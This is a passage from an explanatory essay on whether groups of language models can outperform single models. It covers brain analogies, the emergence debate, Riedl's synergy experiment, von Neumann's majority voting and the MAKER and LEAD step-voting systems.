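Even in brains, simply adding parts may not help much. *Of mice and men* uses computer reconstructions to compare the upper layers of the mouse and human cortex. The human networks are more complex, with more and larger groups of neurons in which every member connects to every other, even though human pyramidal cells are less densely packed. The study attributes this difference to the shape of the dendrites, which are denser near the cell body in humans, rather than to the number or size of the neurons. If something similar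 holds for collections of language models, then which models can exchange information, and what information they can exchange, should matter more than how many models there are.

Counting each model as a single unit somewhat understates the size of a collection, because each model contains a huge number of simple units. None of these units contains any knowledge of the task, and they are joined by billions of connections whose strengths come from training. In the respects that matter to the argument, a single language model therefore resembles a brain much more closely than a team of models does. This makes the neuron analogy a decent argument that one large network could be intelligent, but a weaker argument that joining several finished networks could produce intelligence.

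### Messages in text

Models in a collection usually exchange text, which conveys only a small part of their internal activity. While Llama 3.3 70B processes a token, each of its 80 layers produces a list of 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one list takes up about 131,000 bits. The token the model then writes is one of about 128,000 possibilities, so it can carry at most 17 bits. That token alone doesn't show another model which alternatives came close or how the first model arrived at its choice. The first model would have to write more tokens to convey that.

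The comparison exaggerates the loss, since much of what those numbers encode is redundant or irrelevant to the recipient. It also does not show that neurons have better channels, since a neuron's channel is very narrow too. A neuron reduces thousands of inputs to a single train of spikes, at most about one per millisecond. The brain compensates by having billions of neurons that can send signals at the same time. Each signal reaches thousands of other neurons, which don't have to read it word by word.

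Communicating in text gives language models an advantage over neurons, which communicate in spikes. Two models from different companies can work together on the first attempt because both have learned the same languages, whereas neurons from two brains couldn't be expected to cooperate if someone connected them. An engineer can also read what the models write to each other.

### Copies with the same weights

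Each neuron has its own shape and its own synapses. Aizenbud and colleagues found that the complexity index varied by about a third even among their 12 rat cells. The strengths of the synapses depend on each animal's experience and add much more variety. The 80 trillion synapses of the cortex can all have different strengths, whereas a thousand copies of Llama 3.3 70B share the same 70 billion weights.

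Copies of a model can still do different work, just as one person can write a report in the morning and check it in the afternoon, but they are likely to make correlated errors. Mixing models from different developers adds some variety, though probably a limited amount, because developers train on much of the same text.

Anything that training adds to one copy of a language model can be passed to all the others by copying a file. People can't copy skills from one brain to another, so each person has to spend years at school learning them.

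### Parts that can attempt the whole task

No neuron understands what the brain is doing. A neuron involved in reading this sentence responds to its inputs in the same way whatever the sentence is about. A language model, however, can read the instructions for a whole task, judge what it requires and usually attempt all of it alone.

Any single neuron would score zero on an exam, so everything a brain achieves is a gain over its best neuron. The best language models, however, already answer nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' elementary prompts alone, so a collection could add only a few points. A collection could gain more on tasks that are too long or too varied for one model, and the brain is a better guide to what it could achieve on them.

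Competent parts can also interfere with each other. A model may redo work that another has finished, misinterpret its role or abandon a correct answer because another model sounds confident. A single neuron has no answer to abandon, so it can't fail in that last way. But competent parts need far less wiring. Two models can divide up a task in a few sentences, whereas neurons can do so only through a long process of adjustment.

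### Connections that change with experience

The most important difference is that a brain builds and adjusts its own connections. When an animal learns, some synapses become stronger and others weaker, depending largely on the activity of the cells they join. Neurons also form new synapses and lose old ones.

Makarov and colleagues review evidence that this rewiring contributes to learning. In one simulation, a neuron could store about ten times as much when its branching dendrites responded nonlinearly and its connections could move. Mice without the CCR5 gene replace their synapses unusually fast and learn to fear a threatening situation much sooner than ordinary mice. An artificial network of spiking units learned to distinguish two handwritten digits faster, and with far fewer connections, when its connections could form and disappear.

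A recent simulation shows how much of a neuron's function depends on its connections. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) uses a deep network, like the one Beniaguev and colleagues built, to imitate a rat layer 5 cell. Ordinary training methods can then calculate how each synapse should change to reduce the error, and the resulting synapse settings are put into a detailed simulation of the cell. With one set of synapses the simulated cell classified images, with another it classified sounds, and with others it solved exclusive-or and 10-bit parity (whether an odd number of ten inputs are 1). Only the strengths and positions of the synapses changed between tasks.

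This shows what a neuron's connections could make it do, but not how it would learn to do it, because living cells have no artificial stand-in to calculate with. Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, come closer to explaining the learning. They derived a learning rule from the physics of currents in dendrites, and their simulated neurons adjusted only their synapses to learn computations that usually require a network.

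In most collections of language models, an engineer decides which model does what, who reads whose output and in what order. In the investors' task described in the first section, for example, the links between the components were the same after a hundred cases as before the first. If one component kept misreading a table, the others did not learn to rely on it less. A system can keep notes that its components read later, which changes their behaviour somewhat, but the notes are more like a diary than like a synapse. (The weights inside the models are normally frozen as well.)

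Such links between models are hard to train because, as in brains, it is difficult to work out how much each connection contributed to a result. Inside an artificial network, training uses calculus to do this. A tiny change in a weight causes a tiny change in the output, so training can trace the error back to every weight. This method fails between models because messages consist of whole tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many courses of action and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to good results. It doesn't need to trace small changes backwards, but a run with a hundred messages may produce only one score, which gives little information about which messages helped.

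### Orchestrators that learn whom to ask

Some researchers now train the links, or at least the component that controls them. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang et al., 2025) describes a "puppeteer" that chooses which agent acts next based on the task and the work so far. After each run, the puppeteer receives a reward that is higher for better answers and lower for more computation, and reinforcement learning makes the choices made in high-reward runs more likely. On tests that included mathematics, general knowledge and software development, the trained system outperformed the fixed arrangements it was compared with and used less computation. Training also changed the pattern of links, with the puppeteer using a smaller group of agents more intensively and returning to the same agents in loops.

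This is a modest counterpart to a brain's learning, because the links depend on experience and nobody specified the final pattern. But the puppeteer chooses among a fixed set of agents and learns when to call each one. The agents do not learn to understand one another better.

*ToolOrchestra* (2025), by Su, Diao and colleagues, addresses the equal-cost question more directly. They trained a small model with 8 billion weights to call other models and tools, and rewarded it for low cost as well as correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, one of the models it could call. The small model was also about two and a half times as efficient as GPT-5. The lower cost is a stronger result than the small gain in score, and it comes from learning when the expensive model is unnecessary.

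Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, applied the method on a larger scale in Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The orchestrator learns to start up to 100 subagents that work in parallel, while the subagents' weights stay fixed. Early in training it tended to do everything itself, so the developers at first gave it extra reward for working in parallel. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, a single agent scored 60.6 and the group scored 78.4. A single agent that managed its context window better scored 74.9, so one agent could get most of the group's apparent benefit. The group also finished wide searches several times faster.

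In all three systems, learning stops when training ends. The orchestrator then applies a fixed policy, so it can respond to new tasks but does not improve by doing them. A brain keeps changing its connections as it uses them.

### Models that exchange internal states

Other researchers have tried replacing text with activations, the numbers a model computes internally, which carry more information. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, pause one model halfway through its layers, combine its activations with another model's, and let it continue. On coordination games and reasoning tests, this performed up to 27% better than communicating in text and used less than a quarter of the computation.

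Two later methods pass on the cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that a model's attention mechanism uses. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to translate one model's cache for another, because models of different designs store it in different forms. Accuracy was about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than when the same models exchanged text, and answers came about twice as fast. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no extra training. Each agent does its intermediate reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, then passes the resulting cache to the next agent. Across nine tests, this gave up to 14.6% higher accuracy than the alternatives and cut the tokens written by 71 to 84%.

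The savings look more dependable than the gains in accuracy, since "up to" describes the best case and the experiments used fairly small open models. The gains suggest that communicating through text limited these collections somewhat. But 3 to 5 points is far less than one would expect if the communication channel were the main difference between a collection of models and a brain.

Richer communication also makes it less clear that the models are a collection rather than a single system. When an agent receives the whole cache of an identical copy, it is almost as if it had done the earlier work itself, and the two agents behave much like one model that received a new instruction halfway through. A trained translator between two different models is, in effect, an extra layer that joins them into one larger network. If developers also trained all the links together with the models, the result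 would be much more like a brain, but it would be a single system with specialised regions. The argument from neurons would then support building a better model more than assembling a team.

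## Emergence in large models and in groups of models

Single language models have seemed to gain new abilities just by getting bigger, which is another reason to expect a lot from collections of them. If adding parameters can do this, perhaps adding models can too. That argument depends on whether the abilities were really new and on whether adding models to a group is much like adding parameters to a model.

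### Abilities that appeared with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They measured scale mainly by the computation used in training, which tends to rise with the number of parameters. They listed dozens of examples, and in most of them performance stays near chance over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply.

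Arithmetic is the best-known case of emergence. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

Another case is Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands a word's meaning in a particular sentence. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture. Wei and colleagues concluded that further scaling might bring more unforeseen abilities.

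### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a test gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. The table shows this probability for answers of 50 tokens.

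| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the model's per-token accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, but its test score rises from almost zero to 60%. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would more likely than not score zero, which looks like a complete lack of the ability. The formula treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not really true, but it matched the published curves fairly well.

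Schaeffer and his colleagues tested whether apparent emergence depends on the scoring rule, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When they counted how many tokens of each answer needed correcting, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give either full credit or none. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts".

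Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, and on six tasks they found that the probability that models assigned to the right answer rose while accuracy was still near chance. They thought the scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose between a few options.

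### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The critics' own measures have weaknesses. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000, so counting wrong tokens may be a poor measure of whether it can add.

Some jumps in performance also remain when the scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct option on two collections of exam questions. Performance still rose sharply once the training error fell below a certain level.

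*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its experiments, many models of the same size start training from different random points, and on some tasks their results fall into two clusters, successes and failures. Anyone who trains one model per size may therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on which cluster each model lands in. According to Berti and colleagues, the probability of success rises smoothly with size, although individual models tend to succeed or fail outright. They also report that Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions.

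In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models at the moment an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of small open models with saved copies from many stages of training. In one task, the model reads a sequence, then reads it again without the last item and has to supply that item. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

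At the same point, several of the model's attention heads changed. An attention head is a part of a layer that learns which earlier tokens to draw on. One head learned to look at the preceding token and another learned to copy, and the task required both. When Baherwani and colleagues put the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the earlier copy of the model, that copy gained most of the ability.

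The scoring rule probably exaggerated many of the published jumps, but some abilities appear abruptly during training. Researchers still disagree about how common this is, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues think a curve of test scores, smooth or abrupt, cannot settle whether a large model shows emergence. A program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last loop, and nobody would call the result emergent. In physics, emergence usually means that a system has organised itself so that a much simpler description predicts its behaviour. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass without following each molecule.

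Krakauer and colleagues add that emergence is harder to show for systems that learn. Water molecules are all alike and follow simple rules, so any order in the flow comes from their interactions. Training adjusts each component of a language model individually, using a vast amount of human writing, so the order may come from the text. A compact internal model that the network uses would be better evidence. A possible example comes from a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider this suggestive but incomplete, partly because a later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb.

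They reserve the term "emergent intelligence" for solving many problems with a few such ideas, as physicists do when they use the inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. On this view, language models have at best emergent capabilities, each of which may be impressive but hard to adapt to anything else.

This standard is probably too strict as a test of general intelligence, because a system that could do everything people do would matter even if its internal workings were messy. But looking for a simpler description of the whole is useful for groups of models, because it suggests asking whether any property of the group predicts its behaviour better than facts about its members do.

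### Synergy and redundancy

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) addresses that question with a measurement based on the difference between redundancy, which is information that each of several parts provides separately, and synergy, which is information they provide only together.

Exclusive-or is the simplest example of synergy. Two fair coins, A and B, are tossed, and the target is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only A can't tell what the target is, because B is equally likely to match A or differ from it, and the same is true for someone who sees only B. Someone who sees both coins knows the target. In the table, one bit is the information needed to learn the result of a fair coin toss.

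| What the target is | Bits from A alone | Bits from B alone | Bits from both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single toss that A and B both report | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| A's own toss | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to A |
| Whether the two tosses differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

Real cases mix these kinds, so partial information decomposition splits the information that A and B jointly give about a target into four amounts: unique to A, unique to B, redundant and synergistic. Because the data give only three quantities (the information from A, from B and from both together), the method also needs a rule that defines redundancy. Researchers have proposed several, and Riedl checked his results with more than one.

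### A guessing game for ten agents

Riedl's agents played a game that other researchers had designed for people. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, and they don't know the size of the group or one another's guesses. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose ten agents must guess numbers that add up to 137, and all follow the same sensible strategy of guessing the middle of the remaining range. They each guess 25, 12, 18, 15, 13 and then 14, for totals of 250, 120, 180, 150, 130 and 140. Now 13 is too low and 14 is too high, so identical agents can never win. The agents need to guess differently while still aiming at the same target. For instance, they would win if seven guessed 14 and three guessed 13.

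The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups of ten agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint. In the persona condition, each agent also received an invented identity, such as a quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third condition used the personas and told the agents to consider what the others might guess and adjust their guesses to complement the group. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind prompt, after the psychologists' term for reasoning about other minds.

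He then used two main tests for synergy. The first measures how well two agents' current guesses predict their next guesses, and how much of that prediction requires knowing both current guesses. The second checks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do when their contributions are added up.

### What the groups did

Both tests showed statistically significant synergy when all groups were pooled, but the evidence from individual groups was much weaker. In the test based on the group's error, only about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% significance level, no more than expected by chance, so that test's significant result depends entirely on pooling. In the test on pairs, about 32% of groups passed.

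Synergy also differed from useful cooperation. In the pair test, 37% of plain groups passed, compared with only 18% of theory-of-mind groups. A group can swing uselessly between too high and too low and still have a pattern that no single member reveals.

Agents in the theory-of-mind groups also settled into distinct roles more often, such as habitually guessing higher or lower than the others. These were the only groups in which sets of three agents carried significant information about the group's next error. But the best pair in each set predicted that error about as well as all three agents, so the coordination seems to have been simple alignment that didn't need three agents at once.

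To rule out other explanations, Riedl shuffled guesses among the agents in each round, which destroys any stable roles, and shuffled blocks of rounds, which disrupts coordination over time. He also compared the groups with simulated agents that mechanically guess the midpoint and so cannot coordinate. One stricter version of the pair test subtracted the behaviour of these simulated agents and sorted guesses into three levels instead of two. It found synergy only in the theory-of-mind groups. With the same three levels but a simpler correction for trends over time, only the theory-of-mind groups showed no synergy. Riedl attributes the discrepancy to sparse data, and it is a good reason not to put much weight on any one of these tests.

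The prompts made no significant difference to how often GPT-4.1 groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. This fits the game, in which agents have to share a goal but make different guesses. Riedl also ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models, and the proportion of groups that won is shown below.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
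|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas helped all four models at least a little, but asking agents to think about one another lowered the success rate of three of them compared with personas alone. Qwen3 often got stuck in its reasoning. It would note that 8 was too low and 9 too high, conclude that the game was impossible and reread the instructions, without accepting that the other agents had changed their guesses. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

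The experiment supports the modest conclusion that prompts can change how a group of language models coordinates. It doesn't show that a group can do more than a single model can, which Riedl says he did not try to show. The game is hard only because the group has to play it without talking. A single agent that chose the total itself, from 0 to 500, could find any target in at most nine guesses.

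### Why bigger models are a poor guide to bigger groups

When developers train a larger model, they adjust all its parts together to reduce the same error. The two heads that Baherwani and colleagues studied came to complement each other because they learned at the same time. Neither head would have been much use for the task on its own.

Adding an agent to a group does not do this, because the existing agents' weights stay the same. A larger model also usually gets more training computation, and often more data, whereas another copy of GPT-4.1 adds no new knowledge. In Riedl's preliminary runs, larger groups won less often.

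Agents can still adapt to one another through what they read. Riedl's agents saw the history of the game, and some developed steady roles from it. But these roles exist only in the context window and disappear when the game ends. Training orchestrators by reinforcement learning, as in the previous section, is somewhat closer to how a model's parts develop, though the agents an orchestrator directs usually have frozen weights.

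The dispute over single models therefore matters less for groups of models than it seems. The sudden abilities, if real, are evidence of what joint training can do. Even if they are products of the scoring rule, groups of models might achieve something new by dividing up work or checking each other's answers.

### A new ability or a better score

Small gains in accuracy on each token of a long answer can also make a group of models seem to have a new ability when it doesn't. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time has a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 tokens of an answer right. If five copies voted on every token and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.1% of the time, and the chance of getting all 50 right would rise to 65%. On an all-or-nothing test this would look like a new ability, even though each copy could already do every step most of the time.

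Repeated attempts can mislead in the same way. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. If a group with the same budget also succeeds 92% of the time, it has not become better at generating right answers. It may still have done something useful, such as recognising the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones, but any new ability would be in recognising answers rather than generating them.

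A group would have a new ability if it regularly succeeded at a kind of task on which its best member made essentially no progress, even with the whole group's budget, many attempts and credit for partial answers. The group's success should also depend on interaction between its members, which researchers could check by withholding messages or replacing them with messages from other runs, much as Riedl shuffled guesses. And the difficulty should come from the task itself, unlike in the guessing game, where it comes from dividing the total among agents who can't talk.

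Suppose that a model never gets past the first step of a certain kind of proof, however often it tries. If several copies completed such proofs when they could exchange ideas, but failed when someone scrambled their messages, the group would have an ability that its members lack.

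## A million error-free steps from small models

A collection of models can be useful without having any new ability if it always gets right what its members get right only most of the time. This matters most in long tasks, where even a model that gets 99% of steps right has practically no chance of completing a million without a mistake. Designers of early computers had the same problem with unreliable parts, and one remedy they considered was to run several copies and take a vote. This also works for language models, as long as the mistakes are random.

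### Von Neumann's majority organ

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he had guessed that it must be possible, since animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy parts. His basic component, the majority organ, receives three signals, each 0 or 1, and outputs the value that at least two of them share.

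Suppose three copies of a machine work on the same input and send their answers to a majority organ. Each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η), and all three are wrong with probability η³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

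The majority organ is unreliable too, and with probability ε it gives the opposite of the output it should. The final answer is wrong if the majority is wrong and the organ works, or if the majority is right and the organ fails. Adding the two cases gives the new error probability:

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

A long computation has to repeat this many times, feeding the results of each round of voting into the next. The table shows how an initial error of 10% changes over several rounds, first with good majority organs and then with bad ones.

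| Round of voting | Error if ε is 1% | Error if ε is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 30.9% |
| After many rounds | 1.0% | 50% |

The error stops changing when η′ equals η. An error of 50% always satisfies that equation. The other two solutions, η = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))), are separate from 50% only if ε is below one-sixth. Then an error that starts under 50% settles at the smaller solution, slightly above ε. If ε is one-sixth or more, repeated voting drives the error towards 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

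Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, derived the exact noise limit for components with any odd number of inputs, k. The limit is ½ − 2^(k−2)/(kC), where C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 items from k − 1. This gives 16.7% for three inputs (which Hajek and Weller proved in 1991), 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven. The limit approaches 50% as k grows. The result covers circuits in which each component sends its output to only one other.

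Voting only preserves a signal. To compute something new, an organ has to combine different signals, and its chance of error can be as high as ε + 3η because a mistake in any input may spoil the output. Von Neumann alternated computing steps with voting steps, a design he could guarantee to be reliable only if ε was below 0.73%. The same distinction applies to agents. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that a gate in a noisy circuit can correct errors because its inputs are redundant copies. An orchestrator usually receives different parts of a task from its agents, so one agent's part can't correct another's.

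Von Neumann's designs needed far too much redundancy for the machines of 1952. His first tripled the number of components with each additional step, so a computation of 160 consecutive steps would have needed about 2 × 10^76 of them. His second carried each signal on a large bundle of lines. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each failing 0.5% of the time, he estimated that about 14,000 lines per signal would keep errors eight hours apart. Once components are reliable enough, a little more redundancy makes errors much rarer. In this example, 25% more lines would make them 1,600 times rarer.

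All of this assumes that a part is equally likely to fail whatever its inputs and history. Von Neumann called this "an unrealistic assumption" and expected the failure rates of real neurons to vary with both.

### Voting on every move

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. When they had to write out every move, leading models of 2025 usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but almost never with many more.

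*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a wrong move. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small, non-reasoning OpenAI model.

Each call to the model handles one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The reply gives the next move and the resulting position, which the software copies into the next prompt. A model that writes the whole solution at once has to work from a growing record of its own output and gradually becomes less reliable. In MAKER the prompt stays short, and the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks increased.

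The software asks for each move several times, until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and reverse every vote. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its reversed version. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins. All s steps are therefore right with probability

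(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle with p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Average votes per step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 1 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

With four times as many calls, a task that had almost no chance of success becomes almost certain to succeed. Errors fall as steeply as in von Neumann's bundles. Each vote added to the required lead, k, makes them about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The total number of calls therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

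MAKER also avoids von Neumann's limit of one-sixth. His majority organs made mistakes, but MAKER counts votes with ordinary software, which for practical purposes never miscounts. With the counter's error rate ε at zero, the model only has to be right more than half the time, or at least more often than it gives any one wrong answer. If another language model counted the votes, counting errors would become a problem again.

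Small subtasks matter as much as the votes do. If one reply had to cover 1,000 moves, a model with p = 0.99 would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would take a very long time to get two matching correct replies. A one-move reply is usually right, so it takes only a few attempts to get two that match.

### Discarding suspicious replies

Meyerson and colleagues tried to reduce correlated errors, which voting can't remove, by discarding any reply that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and asking again. They reasoned that a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to write too much. Roughly 1 in 1,000 replies of ordinary length were wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 of those over about 700 tokens.

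In one overlong reply, the model counted three legal moves when the instructions said there should be only one. It went over the same position repeatedly, suggested that it might have misunderstood the stacks, and reached the token limit in the middle of its answer.

Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much. They had a more important effect on steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, the whole run should have had at most one or two such steps. It had many more when the software accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such replies removed some of the excess.

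Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a random sample of moves and used the formula to estimate what the run would cost with each. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1-mini with voting was much cheaper. Reasoning models with higher prices per reply would have cost more even if they had never made a mistake, because the run needed a million replies. In two separate runs over 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice. A lead of three votes was enough for a 95% chance of success.

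One step still needed 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in many replies the model treated the bottom disk of one peg as the top one, so it moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. These replies put disk 13 in two different places in the list, so the software counted them as two different answers, which made it easier for the right answer to get ahead. Meyerson and colleagues could not explain why this step was so much harder than the others. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one bad wording doesn't cause the same error in every copy.

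### What the prompt already contained

The strategy in the prompt has two rules. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve that disk. These rules solve the puzzle for any even number of disks, so the model never had to work out how to solve it.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can follow the same rules. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out instructions over a very long task, and it suits that purpose because every step has a known correct answer. But a single agent that wrote and ran the program would produce the same million moves at a tiny fraction of the cost, so MAKER doesn't pass the equal-cost test on this puzzle.

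The MAKER paper also calls the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that no single-agent system could have solved the problem. This is true only of a single model that has to write out all the moves in one run. Every agent in MAKER is a call to the same model with the same instructions. One copy, called more than three million times in a row with a fresh prompt each time, would have done as well, but more slowly. The improvement came from short prompts and repeated votes, and very little of it depended on having many agents.

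### Hard steps in a shorter puzzle

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same voting rule to a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row of cells starts with n red pieces on the left, n blue pieces on the right and one empty cell between them, and the two colours have to change places. Pieces can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one piece of the other colour. With one piece a side, red slides forward, blue jumps over it, and red slides into the cell blue left. With n pieces a side, the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 195 for 13 pieces a side.

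As in MAKER, the prompt gave the strategy and each call handled one move. The model was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. With a lead of three, it solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12, and none with 13. The method failed here in under 200 moves, though it had completed over a million moves of Towers of Hanoi.

The difference lies in how the errors are distributed. In Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero on most steps but above 50% on a few. If the model gives the right answer to one of these steps 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the odds of the right answer winning are (0.4/0.6)^k, where k is the lead in votes needed to win. With a lead of three, the right answer wins 23% of the time, so one such step limits the whole run to a 23% chance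 of success, and two limit it to about 5%. Extra votes make the result worse because voting favors whichever answer is more common. With a lead of ten, the right answer wins less than 2% of the time.

This can also happen with votes on whole answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting backfired for two small models on most of 198 hard science questions.

The errors were simple. At its two hardest steps with 13 pieces a side, o4-mini mostly left out one piece when copying a long row of red ones, so its new board was too short. It usually chose the right move but recorded the result wrongly. Pushkin and Abbé tested this by taking 32 votes separately on choosing the move and on carrying it out, and found that the model was weaker at carrying it out.

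Their comparison may be somewhat unfair to MAKER, because it used the voting rule without the rule for discarding suspicious replies. In the Hanoi run, MAKER's software rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A few lines of code that counted the checkers would similarly reject a board with a missing piece, which would help a great deal with this particular error. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding replies can correct systematic errors in general, and they are probably right about tasks where nobody knows in advance what a faulty answer looks like.

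Similar errors occur in other long tasks. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through a long chain of tool calls. Arithmetic errors were random, and voting removed almost all of them. Most failed runs failed because the model lost track of the computation. One such mistake, a jump from 40 to 48, recurred at the same place.

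*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) finds the same difference between noise and systematic errors in networks of simple threshold units, like those described in the section on universal computation. With three copies of each unit, a network produced its complete output at noise levels where the original failed early or produced nothing. But the copies did not make the network more tolerant of systematic errors.

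### Looking several moves ahead

Pushkin and Abbé call their remedy lookahead-enhanced atomic decomposition, or LEAD. For each move, the software collects as many independent answers as there are pieces on each side. If they all agree, it accepts the move. Otherwise, it asks the model to write out the next eight moves, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current move, and the voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

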